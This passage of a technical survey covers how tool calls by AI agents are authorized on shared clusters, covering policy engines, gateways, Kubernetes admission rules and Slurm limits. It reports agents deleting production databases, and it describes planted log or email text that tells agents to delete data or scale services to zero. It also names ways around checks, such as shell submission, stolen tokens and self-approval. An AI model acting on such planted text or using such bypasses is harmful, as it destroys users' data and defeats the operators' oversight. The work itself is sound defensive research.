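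There may also be no single best answer. For example, Alice's agent could get its log by reading a directory or by querying the scheduler. Each permission allows things the other doesn't, so which is "least" depends on what the site worries about. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's cost model settles such cases without any discussion of whether the answer is unique.

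Zhu and colleagues tested permissions, delay and user effort, but did not focus on attack success or task completion. They had models generate requests for ten real applications, mostly for email, calendars, files and messages. When models chose the permissions instead of the solver, proprietary models found the minimal set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. The solver also identified six existing connections between agents and services that requested more permissions than they needed.

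MiniScope doesn't stop an attack that stays inside a scope. It does catch an example from Zhu and colleagues, in which a user asks the agent to reply to an email and the email tells the agent to delete it afterwards. The new plan needs permission to delete, so MiniScope asks the user. If the user refuses, the task ends without a reply. But a user who expected to approve sending an email might approve the deletion too.

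In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) set an agent's permissions in two stages. Before deployment, the system audits the agent's tools to establish what each can do and how risky it is. While the agent works, a filter shows it only the tools that the current step needs. They treat too little permission as a fault, as well as too much, because an agent without a tool it needs fails its task.

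### PAuth

An OAuth scope can permit bank transfers, but it can't express "transfer $100 to Bob". *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, which derives permission for the exact transfer from the user's request. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the request, and software sends it to both banks.
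2. At each bank, a model translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software extracts the calls that this bank should expect and the conditions on them, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. Chase's slice is a payment to Citi of a quarter of the balance, if the balance exceeds $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", a signed record of the number and where it came from.
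4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and divides by four. If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthBench, on top of AgentDojo and added shopping tasks. PAuth let all 100 legitimate tasks run without an extra question and stopped all 634 calls that departed from the request by referring them to the user. Ordinary OAuth permission would have allowed every altered call that used a permitted operation. Sharma and colleagues report that four models translated all the AgentDojo tasks correctly.

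These are good results for a narrow problem. Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Their method also needs values that a server can predict from the request. If the agent has to take an email address from a file, for example, no value can match the slice, and the server asks the user. The agent can avoid this by looking up the address first and asking the user to sign a completed request.

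When an agent diagnoses a problem, nearly every important argument to its calls comes from a file. The log determines which directory the agent should look in next, and what it finds there determines the repair. PAuth could reliably restrict an agent to "resubmit job 48213 with twice the memory", but for "find out why my job failed" it would prompt Alice repeatedly.

### Risk-aware causal gating

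In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) hide risky tools from an agent until it needs them and is authorized to use them. They describe each tool by what it requires, what it produces, its risk and the authorization it needs. For example, an email agent doesn't see the tool for sending until a separate step has confirmed the recipient.

If there are several ways to reach the goal, the system prefers the one with the lowest score:

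score = number of steps + *λ* × total risk

Reading has a risk of 0, a reversible change has a risk of 1, and an irreversible or external action has a risk of 4. The operator sets *λ* to control how much extra work the system will accept for a safer route. At the default of 2, one irreversible action adds eight points, so the system would accept a safe route that is up to seven steps longer. An agent investigating a full disk would therefore check sizes and owners before it received a deletion tool.

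Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the benchmark, RiskGate, as a controlled set of tasks. They report that gating eliminated the calls to high-risk tools that the attacks were meant to trigger, while agents still completed tasks that needed authorization. They report the same pattern in seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. The protection failed when planted text could forge an authorization. For example, if an email could mark a recipient as confirmed, the sending tool would become available to the agent.

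Gating doesn't stop an agent from passing bad arguments to a tool it already has, and it treats reading as low risk. Alice's agent could therefore have a file reader from the start and use it to read project B's files. The method also needs someone to describe every tool accurately, which is impractical for a shell.

None of these four tests involved a supercomputer or a Kubernetes cluster. Banking and office tasks have a few dozen well-defined tools, and their requests often name the recipient, the amount or the file. Such requests are much easier for a policy model to handle than a request to find out why something broke.

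### Misread requests and exploratory work

A model can infer the wrong policy from an honest request. If Alice writes "clean up my failed runs", she might mean last night's or all of them, and she might want their results moved or deleted. A policy model that misreads her request will permit the wrong action. If the agent uses the same model, as in Progent's main test, it may well misread the request in the same way, and the policy will then permit the agent's mistake. Policies derived from the request are better at blocking actions that no reasonable reading includes, such as deleting PocketOS's production volume during a task in the staging environment.

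Permissions are harder to write for exploratory tasks, because the right ones may not exist at the start. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that summarizes a GitLab issue, learns that it depends on another issue, and decides to summarize both. The user would probably be pleased, although the agent changed its task because of text on a web page. They suggest judging such a change by where the text came from and how far the change goes. In Alice's case, the agent should be cautious on both counts, even though the lead to project B was correct, because it came from a log that her colleagues can influence and it leads to another tenant's data.

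One response is to infer permissions only from trusted text, as Progent's first policy, PAuth's slices and the ceiling in *Authority Is Not a String* all do. Progent's first policy alone stopped most of the attacks in AgentDojo, and Shi and colleagues attribute this to many requests having clearly defined goals. However, this approach can't supply information that the request lacks. The request also isn't always trustworthy, because users may paste material from elsewhere into it, as Zhu and colleagues note. A person asking about a failed job, for example, is quite likely to paste the error message.

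The limits in the request also have to remain in force throughout a long task. When an agent's history grows too large, the program around it usually replaces older parts with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which the summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the user's constraints. It recommends extracting those constraints from the user's messages before the agent reads anything else, so that planted text can't alter the list. If Alice says "don't use more than an hour of the allocation", that limit belongs in the policy, which doesn't change when the history is summarized.

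When an agent can't know what access it needs until it is working on a task, the usual approach is to start with narrow permissions and widen them with approval. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that the Model Context Protocol recommends this approach, with agents requesting more scopes as they need them. In Progent's test, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. But that is the share for office tasks, and a diagnosis that keeps leading to new directories would probably need more expansions.

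Frequent requests can also tire people. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope prompted for confirmation between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the kind of user. Sharma and colleagues argue that people who keep getting detailed prompts eventually switch on automatic approval. Grigorev had switched off his agent's prompts before the agent destroyed his database.

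A centre could ask Alice only when she has information that the software lacks. Progent can approve some kinds of expansion automatically and send others to a person. The centre could let the agent extend its reading within project A, refuse all deletion, and ask Alice about anything in project B. She can answer a specific question such as "May the agent check the size of `wing.h5` in project B, once?" because she knows whether her job uses that file. A general question such as "May the agent read your files?" wouldn't help her tell the genuine lead from the planted one.

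## Checking each action before it runs

A task policy takes effect only when a program checks the agent's tool calls against it. In NIST's terms, a policy enforcement point holds each call while a policy decision point evaluates it. Suppose Alice's agent has read the log of job 48213, and the model then outputs a call to rerun the job script for ten minutes on one node.

1. The request names the tool `submit_job` and gives its arguments. Nothing has reached the scheduler yet.
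2. The enforcement point intercepts the request and sends a description of it to the decision point.
3. The decision point applies its rules and returns allow, deny or ask a person.
4. If the answer is allow, the enforcement point sends the job to the scheduler, using a credential that the agent doesn't need to hold. If the answer is deny, it returns an error message, and the model may try something else.
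5. The enforcement point records the call and the decision.

A check on the `submit_job` tool only works if the agent has no other route to the scheduler. An agent with a shell on the login node can submit the same job with Slurm's `sbatch` command, which bypasses the check.

### What the decision depends on

Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call with seven pieces of information. For Alice's test job, they might look like this:

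| Input | Alice's test job | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Principal chain | Alice, then the diagnosis agent | Signed token |
| Operation | Submit a job | Model |
| Target | Project A's allocation | Model |
| Arguments | `job.sh`, one node, ten minutes | Model |
| Task policy | The rules for diagnosing job 48213 | Site's policy store |
| Time and session | Second test job, no approvals so far | Enforcement point's records |
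| Provenance | The log that the agent read before the request | Program around the model |

The model supplies the operation, target and arguments, so these only describe the requested action. The decision point's other inputs must come from sources the agent can't alter. If the decision point relied on the agent to report whether Alice had approved a job, a hijacked agent could falsely report that she had.

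*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* takes this principle furthest by requiring that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly or before deployment. That would rule out policies that a model writes from the user's request, as in Progent. For a cluster with many users, letting a model write the task policy within limits set by administrators seems a better compromise.

Provenance, the record of which content led to a request, is the hardest input to obtain, and it may not settle the decision. The genuine request to read the damaged file in project B and a hijacked one would both come from the log, so the decision point could use provenance to determine that it should ask Alice, but not to determine which request is genuine.

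The session matters because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a call may be valid as the first step of a task and invalid as the fiftieth. The token may still be valid, but Alice may have changed her instructions, or the agent may have finished the work that justified the call.

### The order of the rules

Two rules can match the same call and conflict, so the decision point needs an order of precedence. A cautious design applies fixed prohibitions first, then other rules that deny, then rules that allow. If no rule matches, it asks for approval or refuses the call. This order prevents anyone from overriding a prohibition by adding a broad permission.

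Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe an open-source program that runs agents inside a host application on the user's own machine. It follows a somewhat different order and stops at the first step that gives an answer:

1. Deny the call if a fixed safety check classes it as unsafe.
2. Deny it if the session is read-only and the tool can change something.
3. Deny it if it matches a prohibition set for this particular run.
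4. Go through the host application's rules in order. The first rule that matches determines whether to allow, ask or deny.
5. Do the same with the rules of the current permission mode. In the mode for editing a project, for example, these typically allow controlled edits to files, ask about broad shell or network actions, and deny destructive commands.
6. If no rule has matched, ask if the tool is marked as needing confirmation. Otherwise allow the call.

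The first three steps can only block an action, so a later rule can't allow what they block. Step 3 is a good place for a task's own prohibitions, such as "don't touch project B". In steps 4 and 5, the order of the rules can change the result. If the host application allows all shell commands and the permission mode denies `rm -rf`, the host's rule matches first and the deletion runs, unless one of the first three steps blocks it. This order lets the application make exceptions to the mode's rules, but an exception that is too broad overrides the mode's protection.

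The last step allows a call to a known tool if no rule matches and nobody has marked the tool as needing confirmation. This is less cautious than the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, although Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative because it refuses malformed calls and unknown tools. Allowing such calls may be reasonable on a person's laptop, where constant questions about harmless tools would be annoying. On a shared cluster, an administrator who adds a tool and forgets to write a rule for it would give every agent unrestricted use of it.

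The decision point also has to handle calls that it can't evaluate. ScopeGate, the checker that *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* proposes, treats every error as a refusal. But an early version still accepted payments whose amount was NaN ("not a number"). It refused a payment only if the amount was greater than the limit, and that comparison is always false for NaN. The corrected version requires a finite number between zero and the limit. A limit on the nodes or minutes of a job could have the same bug.

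### A rule in Rego

Many sites keep such rules in a separate policy engine. A common one is Open Policy Agent, whose language is called Rego. Administrators can then review, test and change the rules without editing the agent's code. This example is a simplified version of a policy from Podala Narasimha:

```rego
package agent.tools

default decision := "deny"

forbidden if {
    input.tool == "scale"
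    input.args.replicas == 0
}

decision := "ask" if {
    not forbidden
    input.tool in {"scale", "restart"}
    startswith(input.args.namespace, "prod-")
    input.args.namespace in data.agents[input.agent].namespaces
}
```

The gateway supplies the tool call as `input`, while `data` holds facts administrators have loaded, such as the namespaces each agent may work in. A rule applies only if every line inside its braces is true. If an agent assigned to the namespace `prod-payments` requests a restart of a service there, all four lines of the second rule are true and the decision is "ask". If it requests setting the service's number of copies to zero, `forbidden` becomes true and the decision falls back to "deny".

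The default also refuses a restart in a test namespace called `dev-payments`, because the restart rule covers only names that begin with `prod-`. Podala Narasimha's full policy has the same gap, although according to the accompanying text such changes should run automatically in development. As written, the policy would let an agent restart a live service with approval but not restart a test copy at all, a false denial that somebody would soon report.

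The policy has another, less obvious gap. It forbids reducing a service to zero copies but lets a person approve a reduction from fifty copies to one, which could overload a busy service and disrupt it almost as much as turning it off. To prevent this, the approver would have to notice the size of the reduction.

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, is a common alternative. It denies a request if any "forbid" rule matches, and otherwise allows it only if a "permit" rule matches, regardless of the order of the rules.

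### Rules or a model as the judge

A model could make the decision instead of a rule engine. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared the two approaches on 20 scenarios. Twelve involved a single call, such as listing files or deleting a system file, and eight were workflows in which permitted steps might be unsafe together.

Ravindran and Deochake built three checkers. One used logic rules and a solver, one was hand-written Python, and one was the open model gpt-oss-120b with written instructions. All three received the same prepared facts about each tool and task, such as whether a tool sends data over the network and whether the task permits it. The researchers then weakened the Python and model checkers to find out what the rules contributed.

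| Checker | Correct | Wrongly refused | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic rules | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Python | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with full instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Python without rules on combinations | 16 of 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Model without explicit rules | 15 of 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Python without several further rules | 12 of 20 | 2 | 6 |

Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that the test set is small and that they designed it alongside the rules, so the perfect scores mostly confirm that all three checkers carry out the same policy. They don't show that any of the three would work well on a real cluster. The weakened versions are more informative. Without rules on combinations, the Python checker judged every individual call correctly but allowed four unsafe workflows. Without explicit rules, the model made five mistakes even though it had all the facts, and four of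 them were refusals of legitimate work.

Checkers also need facts about each tool. ToolGuardian collects these from the tool's description, its system calls, a trial run and its source code, and also uses them to decide whether to admit the tool at all. In a test with eight harmless and eight malicious tools, each of the three checkers judged 88% of the tools correctly with evidence from the first three sources. Adding the source code reduced accuracy to 81% for the logic rules and 69% for the Python checker, because it revealed powerful functions in harmless tools, such as running other programs, and the checkers rejected some of those tools. Nearly all tools for operating a cluster have such functions.

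Rules give the same answer every time, and an administrator can trace which rule refused a call. But a wrong rule repeats its error whenever it applies. A model can interpret situations that no rule covers, but its answers may vary, and it has to run again for every decision. In ToolGuardian, the model read about 2,700 tokens (words or word fragments) and wrote about 600 per decision.

The more serious weakness is that a model that reads the log to judge whether a request is reasonable may follow the same planted instructions as the agent. ToolGuardian's model received prepared facts, so its perfect score is weak evidence that a model reading raw logs would do as well. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a compromise in which a model extracts attributes of the request and fixed rules decide whether to allow it. For Alice's job, the model might label a script as "reads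 another project's files", and a rule would then refuse it. Planted text could still cause a false label, but it could not affect rules that don't depend on the model's labels.

This suggests that rules should block anything that must never happen, and that a model, if used at all, should only decide which permitted actions to ask about before they run. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues would use risk scores to require extra approval or logging, but not to replace fixed prohibitions.

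### Where the check can sit

Surapani and colleagues list six places for the enforcement point, from a guard next to the model to the service that carries out the operation. A check near the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. A check near the resource is harder to bypass but often receives only a credential and an operation. The main options for a cluster are:

| Place | What the check can use | What can get past it |
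|---|---|---|
| Agent's framework | The request, the plan and earlier steps | Code that calls a tool without using the framework |
| Gateway | The tool, its arguments and the identities in the token | A direct request to the platform |
| Operating system | Files, processes and network connections | A harmful request over a permitted connection |
| Platform's API | The object, the change and the credential | An operation that the rules don't cover |

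At PocketOS, for example, the agent's direct request would have bypassed a gateway but not a check in Railway's API.

The large cloud providers already enforce some policy outside the agent's code, and Surapani and colleagues describe three examples. Amazon's permissions for Bedrock Agents restrict an agent to certain groups of actions. Google's Vertex AI Agent Builder can give each tool its own credential with a limited OAuth scope. Microsoft's Azure assigns the agent's program an identity, and roles attached to that identity limit which services it can use. Because the provider enforces these limits, an agent taken over by planted text can't switch them off.

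These products control which parts of the API an agent can call, but they don't check whether a particular call belongs to the user's task. Surapani and colleagues find that the products don't record which task justifies a call, pass on the limits a person set when delegating, or account for what the agent read earlier. They could block Alice's agent from a storage service it never needs, but not from project B if its role covered both projects.

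No single place both has all the information and is impossible to bypass, so Surapani and colleagues recommend checking actions in several places. This makes more work for administrators, who have to keep several sets of rules consistent.

### Restarting a service on Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's architecture from October 2026 combines a gateway with rules at the Kubernetes API server. The agents run in their own namespace, where network rules let them reach only the gateway, the model and DNS, so they have no route to the API server. Separate tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials for changing the cluster.

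In Podala Narasimha's main example, an alert reports that errors have increased in `checkout`, a service in the namespace `prod-payments`.

1. The alert goes to a planner, the agent that chooses what to do. It carries the identity of the monitoring service that raised it.
2. The planner asks a second agent, the reader, to summarize recent logs and measurements. The reader calls tools through the gateway, which allows it read-only access to `prod-payments`. The planner receives the summary marked as quoted data.
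3. The planner proposes to restart `checkout`. The gateway's policy requires approval for disruptive actions in production, so the gateway holds the call.
4. An on-call engineer approves the exact call. The gateway forwards it to the Kubernetes tool server with a token obtained through token exchange.
5. The tool server sends the change to the API server, which checks it against RBAC and then against the admission rules. If both permit it, Kubernetes replaces the running copies of the service.
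6. The system records every step in one trace, from the alert to the API server's audit entry.

The planner never reads the raw log. A planted line can still distort the summary, but it is less likely to reach the planner as an instruction. Podala Narasimha considers marking text as quoted data helpful, but not a guarantee.

The architecture sorts tools into those that observe, those that propose a change and those that act directly. Tools that observe or propose run automatically in every environment. Proposals can run automatically because the agent only submits a change to a code repository, where a person reviews it before it takes effect. Direct changes run automatically in development, trigger a notification in staging and need approval in production. Deletion is prohibited in production and needs approval elsewhere.

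An approval covers one call and then expires. The gateway ties it to a fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments, so an agent can't get approval for restarting `checkout` and use it to restart something else. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026), a paper about access to company documents, adds that approval of high-stakes actions should go through a channel the agent can neither read nor write. Otherwise, a hijacked agent with control of the user's screen might approve its own request.

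The gateway also keeps a fingerprint of each tool's description. If a supplier adds hidden instructions to a description after a team has approved it, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gateway blocks the tool until somebody reviews it. This doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start.

### Rules at the API server

Suppose an attacker controls a program in `prod-payments` and uses a log line to instruct any agent reading it to scale `checkout` to zero to free up capacity. If the reader includes this instruction in its summary and the planner follows it, the gateway should refuse the call. Podala Narasimha adds an admission rule in case the gateway fails or the agent finds a way around it.

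The rule uses ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, a feature built into the API server. It covers Deployments and StatefulSets, the two kinds of Kubernetes object that usually describe long-running services, and applies to requests from service accounts in the `agents` namespace. Podala Narasimha intends it to stop those accounts from:

- changing anything in the `agents` namespace or in the namespaces that run Kubernetes itself;
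- deleting a Deployment or StatefulSet;
- setting either one's number of copies to zero.

If Kubernetes can't evaluate the rule, it rejects the request. The restart of `checkout` would pass, because it changes the service's description but doesn't delete the service or reduce the number of copies.

This position is useful because every change to these objects goes through the API server, whichever program sends it. An attacker who steals an agent's token and contacts the API server directly bypasses the gateway and any checks that rely on its information about the task. The API server still applies the admission rule, because the token identifies an account in the `agents` namespace.

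However, the sample rule doesn't fit the rest of the architecture. It applies only to service accounts in the `agents` namespace, but in normal operation the agent never contacts the API server. The tool server does, using its own service account in a different namespace. If the gateway wrongly allowed a request to scale `checkout` to zero, the tool server would forward it and the rule would not apply. Podala Narasimha writes elsewhere in the paper that the admission rules should also match the tool servers' identities, so an administrator could fix this by adding a condition.

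The rule also leaves out many kinds of object. It doesn't cover the claims through which services get disk storage, so it would not stop an agent from deleting a database's data, which is roughly what happened at PocketOS. It doesn't cover whole namespaces either. When someone deletes a namespace, Kubernetes itself deletes everything inside, and those deletions don't come from an agent's account.

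These gaps arise because the admission rule allows anything it doesn't prohibit. RBAC allows only what a role grants, so if the tool server's role doesn't include deleting storage or namespaces, RBAC blocks those deletions even when the admission rule misses them.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and no tests by people trying to break the design. The claim that an attack through the log would have to defeat three independent controls therefore rests on analysis of the design, and the third control has a gap. The paper proposes an experiment that would reveal such gaps, in which testers switch off the controls above each check and see whether the check stops the harmful action alone.

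### Frameworks that don't check arguments

Many agents have no such controls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* examined particular versions of three software packages for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. In the versions examined, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex look up the tool that the model named and run it with the arguments the model supplied. They may check that the arguments have the right types, but this check can't detect an attacker's account number in place of a customer's, because both have the same type.

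The Stripe package, which works with payments, lets developers limit the kinds of operation an agent can perform, and a restricted Stripe key adds a second limit. Within those limits, the package passes on whatever amount or customer the model chose. Stripe's remote service may apply further checks that the audit didn't cover.

In a demonstration using a simulated payment service, LangChain carried out a fixed request to send a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate refused the same request because the account was not on a list of verified accounts. It also refused all 48 malformed or disguised calls in a prepared set and allowed all ten legitimate calls. ScopeGate's designer also designed the tests, and ten legitimate calls are far too few to estimate how often it wrongly refuses them.

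Developers can add their own checks to all three packages, so the finding applies only when they haven't. The equivalent on a cluster would be a job-submission tool that accepts any project name. Alice's agent could use it to charge a job to project B, even if its developer had removed every other tool.

### Scripts, plans and pull requests

A check on an action's arguments can miss effects that aren't visible in them. If an agent runs `python fix.py`, the gateway receives the names of a program and a file, but the script might delete a directory or copy data to another project. Surapani and colleagues note that a check wrapped around a tool can't detect such hidden side effects. On a supercomputer, the effect may also come hours later, when the scheduler starts the job on a different machine.

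An approval tied to a fingerprint of the arguments has the same weakness. The path `/projects/a/runs/48213/job.sh` stays the same if a colleague changes the file after Alice approves the job. The enforcement point could also fingerprint the file's contents and submit that exact copy. But the script may call other programs, which may read other files.

The `terraform destroy` command run at DataTalks.Club did not name the production database, because the list of resources to delete was in a separate state file. A rule about arguments could have banned the command altogether, but to allow safe uses, a checker would have needed to compute the list first and apply its rules to that. Terraform can produce such a list, and Kubernetes can report the result of many changes without making them, but most scientific scripts have no equivalent way to preview their effects.

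An agent's proposal can also take effect through another account. In Podala Narasimha's architecture, either Argo CD or Flux applies changes from the code repository after a person accepts them. If an agent proposes removing `checkout` and a hurried reviewer agrees, that program sends the deletion to the API server under its own account. The admission rule for agents doesn't apply to that account, so the reviewer is the only protection.

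The operating system can limit a script's effects without analyzing its code. A process without access to project B's files can't open them, whichever program it runs. But the operating system can't determine whether a request over a permitted connection is appropriate. Surapani and colleagues point out that a sandbox may stop `rm -rf /` but can't tell whether the user authorized an email.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

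A sequence of calls can have an unacceptable result even if every call passes its check. In the simplest case, the calls together use too much of a resource. For example, Alice's task policy allows a test job on one node for up to ten minutes. If her agent submits 500 of these jobs, each one complies, but together they could use about 83 node-hours of project A's allocation.

A limit on the total solves this if the decision point keeps a reliable count that covers all the agent's sub-agents and survives a restart. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a failure in which an agent repeats a step after a crash and receives a new single-use token each time, so one approval leads to several executions. The service that issues the tokens has to count how often each approval has led to an action.

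When a model requests several calls at once, Agentao decides on all of them before it runs any. If Alice had ten minutes of test time left and the agent requested three ten-minute jobs together, a checker that counted only completed jobs would allow all three. To prevent this, the checker has to reserve the time when it approves each job.

Podala Narasimha proposes budgets for tool calls, changes and spending, plus a "circuit breaker" that stops the agent and calls a person. It would trip after repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated refusals, or a change that doesn't improve the problem behind the alert. For example, if `checkout` keeps failing because its database is down, an agent might restart it again and again. The circuit breaker would stop the agent even though each restart is permitted.

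Combinations of data are harder to check than totals. In one of ToolGuardian's examples, an agent queries a database and then updates a project page on GitHub. Both tools are harmless and the task permits each call, but together they could send private records to an outside service, so the checker refuses the update after the query. Similarly, a rule could stop Alice's agent from writing to project A's shared directory once it has read anything in project B.

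Such rules can also block harmless actions. If Alice's agent confirmed that `wing.h5` was damaged, the rule would stop it from saving that conclusion in A's directory, even though the conclusion contains none of B's data. A more precise rule would track the data itself, but this is difficult because a model can summarize or reword what it has read.

Rules about sequences of actions also need better records than most systems keep. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study that applied general rules of this kind to recorded agent runs. The rules caught most multi-step attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the records lacked approvals and times.

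Leaks are hardest to catch when no single call reveals the information. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with statistical databases. Even if a database gives only totals, someone can ask for the combined salary of ten employees and then of nine of them, and subtract to find the tenth person's salary. An agent can do something similar across tools. On a cluster, it might have permission for every query and still combine job names, run times and file sizes to infer what another group is about to publish.

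Surapani and colleagues review 89 sources and conclude that the main unresolved gaps in authorization for agents are limits on such aggregates and enforcement at the moment of the tool call. They find several possible approaches, including tracking where information came from, setting query budgets and requiring human approval of sensitive conclusions, but no settled solution.

The remedies for databases are hard to apply to agents. A database can add small random errors to its totals and remain useful, but random errors in a log would ruin a diagnosis. A limit on the number of queries is easier to enforce, but a legitimate diagnosis may need a hundred files and subtracting two totals takes only two queries, so a limit high enough for the diagnosis would also allow the subtraction.

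## Keeping tenants apart on clusters and supercomputers

A site that runs one diagnosis agent for everyone has to give the agent's account the combined permissions of every project whose members might use it. A check based only on that account's permissions would let the agent read any of these projects' files for any user. A tenant-aware check also uses the current request's tenant to block access to other tenants' files.

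### Where the tenant label comes from

Suppose Alice asks about her failed job in project A, and text planted in the log directs the agent to project B. The model requests `read_file` with the arguments `project="b"` and `path="/projects/b/results.csv"`. The gateway could check this call in two ways:

```rego
# Unsafe: the model wrote both values
allow if input.args.project == owner(input.args.path)

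# Tenant-aware: the project comes from a signed token
allow if input.token.project == owner(input.args.path)
```

Here `owner` looks up which project a file belongs to. The first rule compares "b" with "b" and allows the call. The second compares the "a" in Alice's token with "b" and rejects the call, even though Alice belongs to both projects.

The agent must not be able to choose the label indirectly either. If the agent requests its own tokens, planted text could lead it to request one for project B, and the authorization server might issue it because Alice is a member of that project. Instead, Alice could choose the project when she logs in, or the server could find it by looking up her job number in the scheduler's records. Any sub-agent has to work under the same label.

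The label also has to restrict access after the gateway. If the tool server uses one account with access to every project, a single mistake in the gateway's rules exposes every project. A separate account for each tenant would limit the damage, but administrators would have more accounts to maintain.

The gateway can use the same label to choose which rules apply. Project A might let the agent run short test jobs without approval, while a project with medical records might forbid the agent from sending file contents to an outside model.

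### Memory and caches

An agent service that remembers past failures could save a lot of repeated work. At Harvard, Zheng and colleagues found that after a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But the agents did not retain what they learned between sessions. Among agent users who had failures, 57% had the same failure on at least two separate occasions, typically about nine hours apart.

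Many of these lessons would help other users too, since about 2.1 million jobs ran applications used by several people. Zheng and colleagues suggest sharing memory within a lab or even across the cluster, but warn that useful advice may be mixed with unpublished ideas, private data or credentials. Shared memory could also spread planted text from one tenant to another. A site could keep each tenant's memory private and have staff review entries, such as a note that a library needs a particular compiler, before they go into a common store.

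Caches can leak data in the same way. If the service looks up stored answers only by the wording of the question, Bob in project A could ask for "a summary of the latest results" and receive one that the agent wrote for project B. The cache should store the tenant label with each answer and return the answer only to that tenant. It should also recheck the user's permissions before returning a stored answer, because Bob may have left project A since the agent read the files.

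### Slurm submission plugins

An agent with a shell can bypass a gateway by submitting jobs with `sbatch`, but Slurm's submission plugins can check those jobs too. According to the *Job Submit Plugin API*, documentation from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, the central controller calls the plugin for every submission, whichever command the user ran. The plugin can log the job, change it or reject it with an error message. A second function does the same when someone modifies a job, so an agent can't submit a small job and enlarge it unchecked.

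Most sites would write the plugin as a short Lua script. The controller holds internal locks while the script runs and runs only one copy at a time, so a slow script delays the scheduler for everyone. The plugin therefore suits simple rules, such as a maximum run time, but not calls to a language model or a slow policy server.

Slurm, not the model, gives the plugin the submitting user's ID. But if Alice's agent runs under her account, the plugin can't distinguish its jobs from hers. A site could have the agent's launcher mark its jobs with an environment variable, but the agent could remove the variable, and only `sbatch` sends the environment to the controller.

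### Slurm limits

Slurm can also limit how much each user and project consumes. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* explains that most limits apply to an association, a combination of cluster, account, user and optionally partition. In Slurm, an "account" is a budget, usually a project's, and not a login. Alice therefore has one association for project A and another for project B, and a site can limit them separately. Four of the available limits are especially relevant to agents:

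| Limit | What it caps | What Slurm does at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `MaxSubmitJobs` | Jobs in the system at once | Refuses new jobs |
| `MaxJobs` | Jobs running at once | Makes new jobs wait |
| `MaxWallDurationPerJob` | Length of one job | Refuses the job |
| `GrpTRESMins` | Total resource-minutes for a user or project | Kills running jobs that use the resource and starts no more |

If Alice's agent tried to submit 500 test jobs at once, a `MaxSubmitJobs` limit of 20 would stop it after the first 20. The agent could still submit more as those finished, so a limit on the total is also necessary.

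`GrpTRESMins` provides one, but if the agent mistakenly uses up project A's total, Slurm kills the running jobs of Alice's colleagues as well. The `safe` setting prevents this by starting a job only if enough of the total remains for it to finish. Her colleagues may still be unable to start new jobs.

Administrators can also misjudge which limit takes precedence. A limit attached to a partition's quality of service, a named set of limits, normally overrides one attached to a user. In SchedMD's example, the user's association allows 4 running jobs and the partition's quality of service allows 20, so the user can run 20. Lowering Alice's limit to restrain her agent might therefore have no effect.

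Slurm also doesn't enforce a limit on a particular type of GPU when a user requests GPUs without naming a type. A user limited to one Tesla GPU who requests two GPUs this way may get two Teslas. SchedMD recommends a submission plugin that makes users name the type.

### Limits on requests to the scheduler

Agents also burden the scheduler by repeatedly checking whether a job has finished. Zheng and colleagues counted 3.18 scheduler queries per job submitted by agents and 1.87 per job submitted by people. Among the users who submitted the most jobs, the ratio reached 14 to 1.

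Slurm 23.02 introduced a limit on the rate of requests. Each user has a bucket of requests that refills at a fixed rate, and when it is empty, Slurm signals the user's programs to wait. Nielsen (2023), in *RPC rate limit support*, reported that this slowed legitimate work at the Technical University of Denmark. One user's workflow program was submitting 500 jobs, but only about two got through every five seconds. Nielsen asked which settings would allow two jobs a second, and the support engineer replied that there was no easy way to convert a job rate into settings.

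This limit works especially badly for a shared agent service. In Nielsen and Cutts (2023), *RPC rate limiting for different users*, Cutts asked how to allow a higher rate for web services that submit jobs for many people. Nielsen answered that the settings were the same for all users, and Cutts found in the source code that the only exception was the administrator account, root. Under that design, an agent service with one username has one bucket for all its tenants, so one tenant's agent delays everyone else's if it sends requests too often. The service's gateway would need a separate limit for each tenant.

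### Limits on filesystem load

It is harder to stop one tenant's agents from slowing the shared filesystem for the others. Much of their load comes from requests for metadata, such as file names, sizes and permissions. An agent that searches a large directory tree may send a request for each directory and more for every file, even if it reads little data. Zheng and colleagues recorded about 433 uses of file-reading and editing tools for every 100 jobs submitted by agents, and about 15 for every 100 submitted by people.

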